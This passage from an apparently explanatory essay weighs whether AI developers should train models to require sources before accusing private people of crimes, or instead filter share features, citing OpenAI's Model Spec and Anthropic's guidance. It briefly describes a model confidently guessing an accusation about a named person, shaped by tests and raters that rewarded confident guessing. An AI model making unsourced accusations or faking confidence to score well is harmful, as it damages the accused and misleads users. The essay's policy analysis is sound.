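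The companies accept part of this argument. Anthropic calls the free flow of information "extremely valuable". OpenAI said when it released an earlier version of the Model Spec that no idea is inherently off limits as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. The current version, quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model that decides what society should choose would be "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

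The usual reply is that designers already choose what models say. A model guesses about Reyes partly because somebody chose a test that rewards guessing, and it may have learned to sound confident from raters who liked confidence. Choices like these shape every chatbot, so a new rule would not be censoring an untouched version. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that capable AI systems need a "clear public framework for how they should behave". A published rule about accusations is also easier to criticise than an accidental result of the scoring.

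This reply shows that developers can't avoid choosing, but it doesn't justify every choice. A rule that requires evidence before accusing a named person of a crime applies to all political views and leaves people free to discuss the subject. Newspapers check a front-page accusation more carefully than a restaurant listing, and few people regard that as censorship. A rule against anything likely to go viral is much harder to defend, because people also share things that are true and important.

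Who imposes the rule also matters. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts governments, so a developer may adopt a cautious policy that Congress could not require. But if courts made developers pay for every damaging repost, they would have a strong financial reason to adopt that policy. A legal standard based on evidence and reasonable care would discourage true speech less than one based on how widely an answer spread.

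### Training the model or filtering the share button

A developer could leave the model unchanged and add stricter checks only to features that invite sharing, such as a button that creates a public link, a tool that writes social media posts, or an account that replies in public. The table supports this approach, because sharing changes the threshold a lot for those features and very little for an ordinary question. The user could still discuss an uncertain accusation in private. Engineers can also adjust the checks in a day if they block too much, whereas retraining a model takes longer and may change its answers on other subjects.

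However, the filter would have missed the answer about Reyes because the homeowner took a screenshot, which no check on a share button can prevent. A filter run by the developer is also not included when someone downloads an open-weight model, while at least some of the caution learned in training stays with the copy unless its new owner removes it. A filter on sharing also does not protect a person whose relative makes sexual images of them in private, a weakness of X's first restrictions on Grok.

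Developers can combine the two methods by training a model to respond to information about where its answer will appear. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec allows for rules that vary with "the surface in which the model is served", and OpenAI can send such rules in messages that users cannot override. In one of these messages, OpenAI could tell the model that its reply will be public and that it must quote a source for any accusation. In a private chat, the same model could discuss a rumour if it made clear that it had found no evidence. This works only when the model receives accurate information. OpenAI acknowledges that a model running inside another company's product may be unable to detect what the end user sees, so the deployer would have to supply the message.

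The case for training models not to make unsourced criminal accusations against private people doesn't depend on how far the accusations are expected to spread. A false answer to one customer can lose a builder a job, and a model that needs a source before making the accusation would prevent both that loss and the sharing of a screenshot. Expected spread is a better reason for extra checks on public replies and on requests to write posts. Anthropic tells Claude that it need not act as "the last line of defense" because other safeguards exist. A developer that relies on this reasoning has to make sure those safeguards cover the features where its model's mistakes spread most widely.
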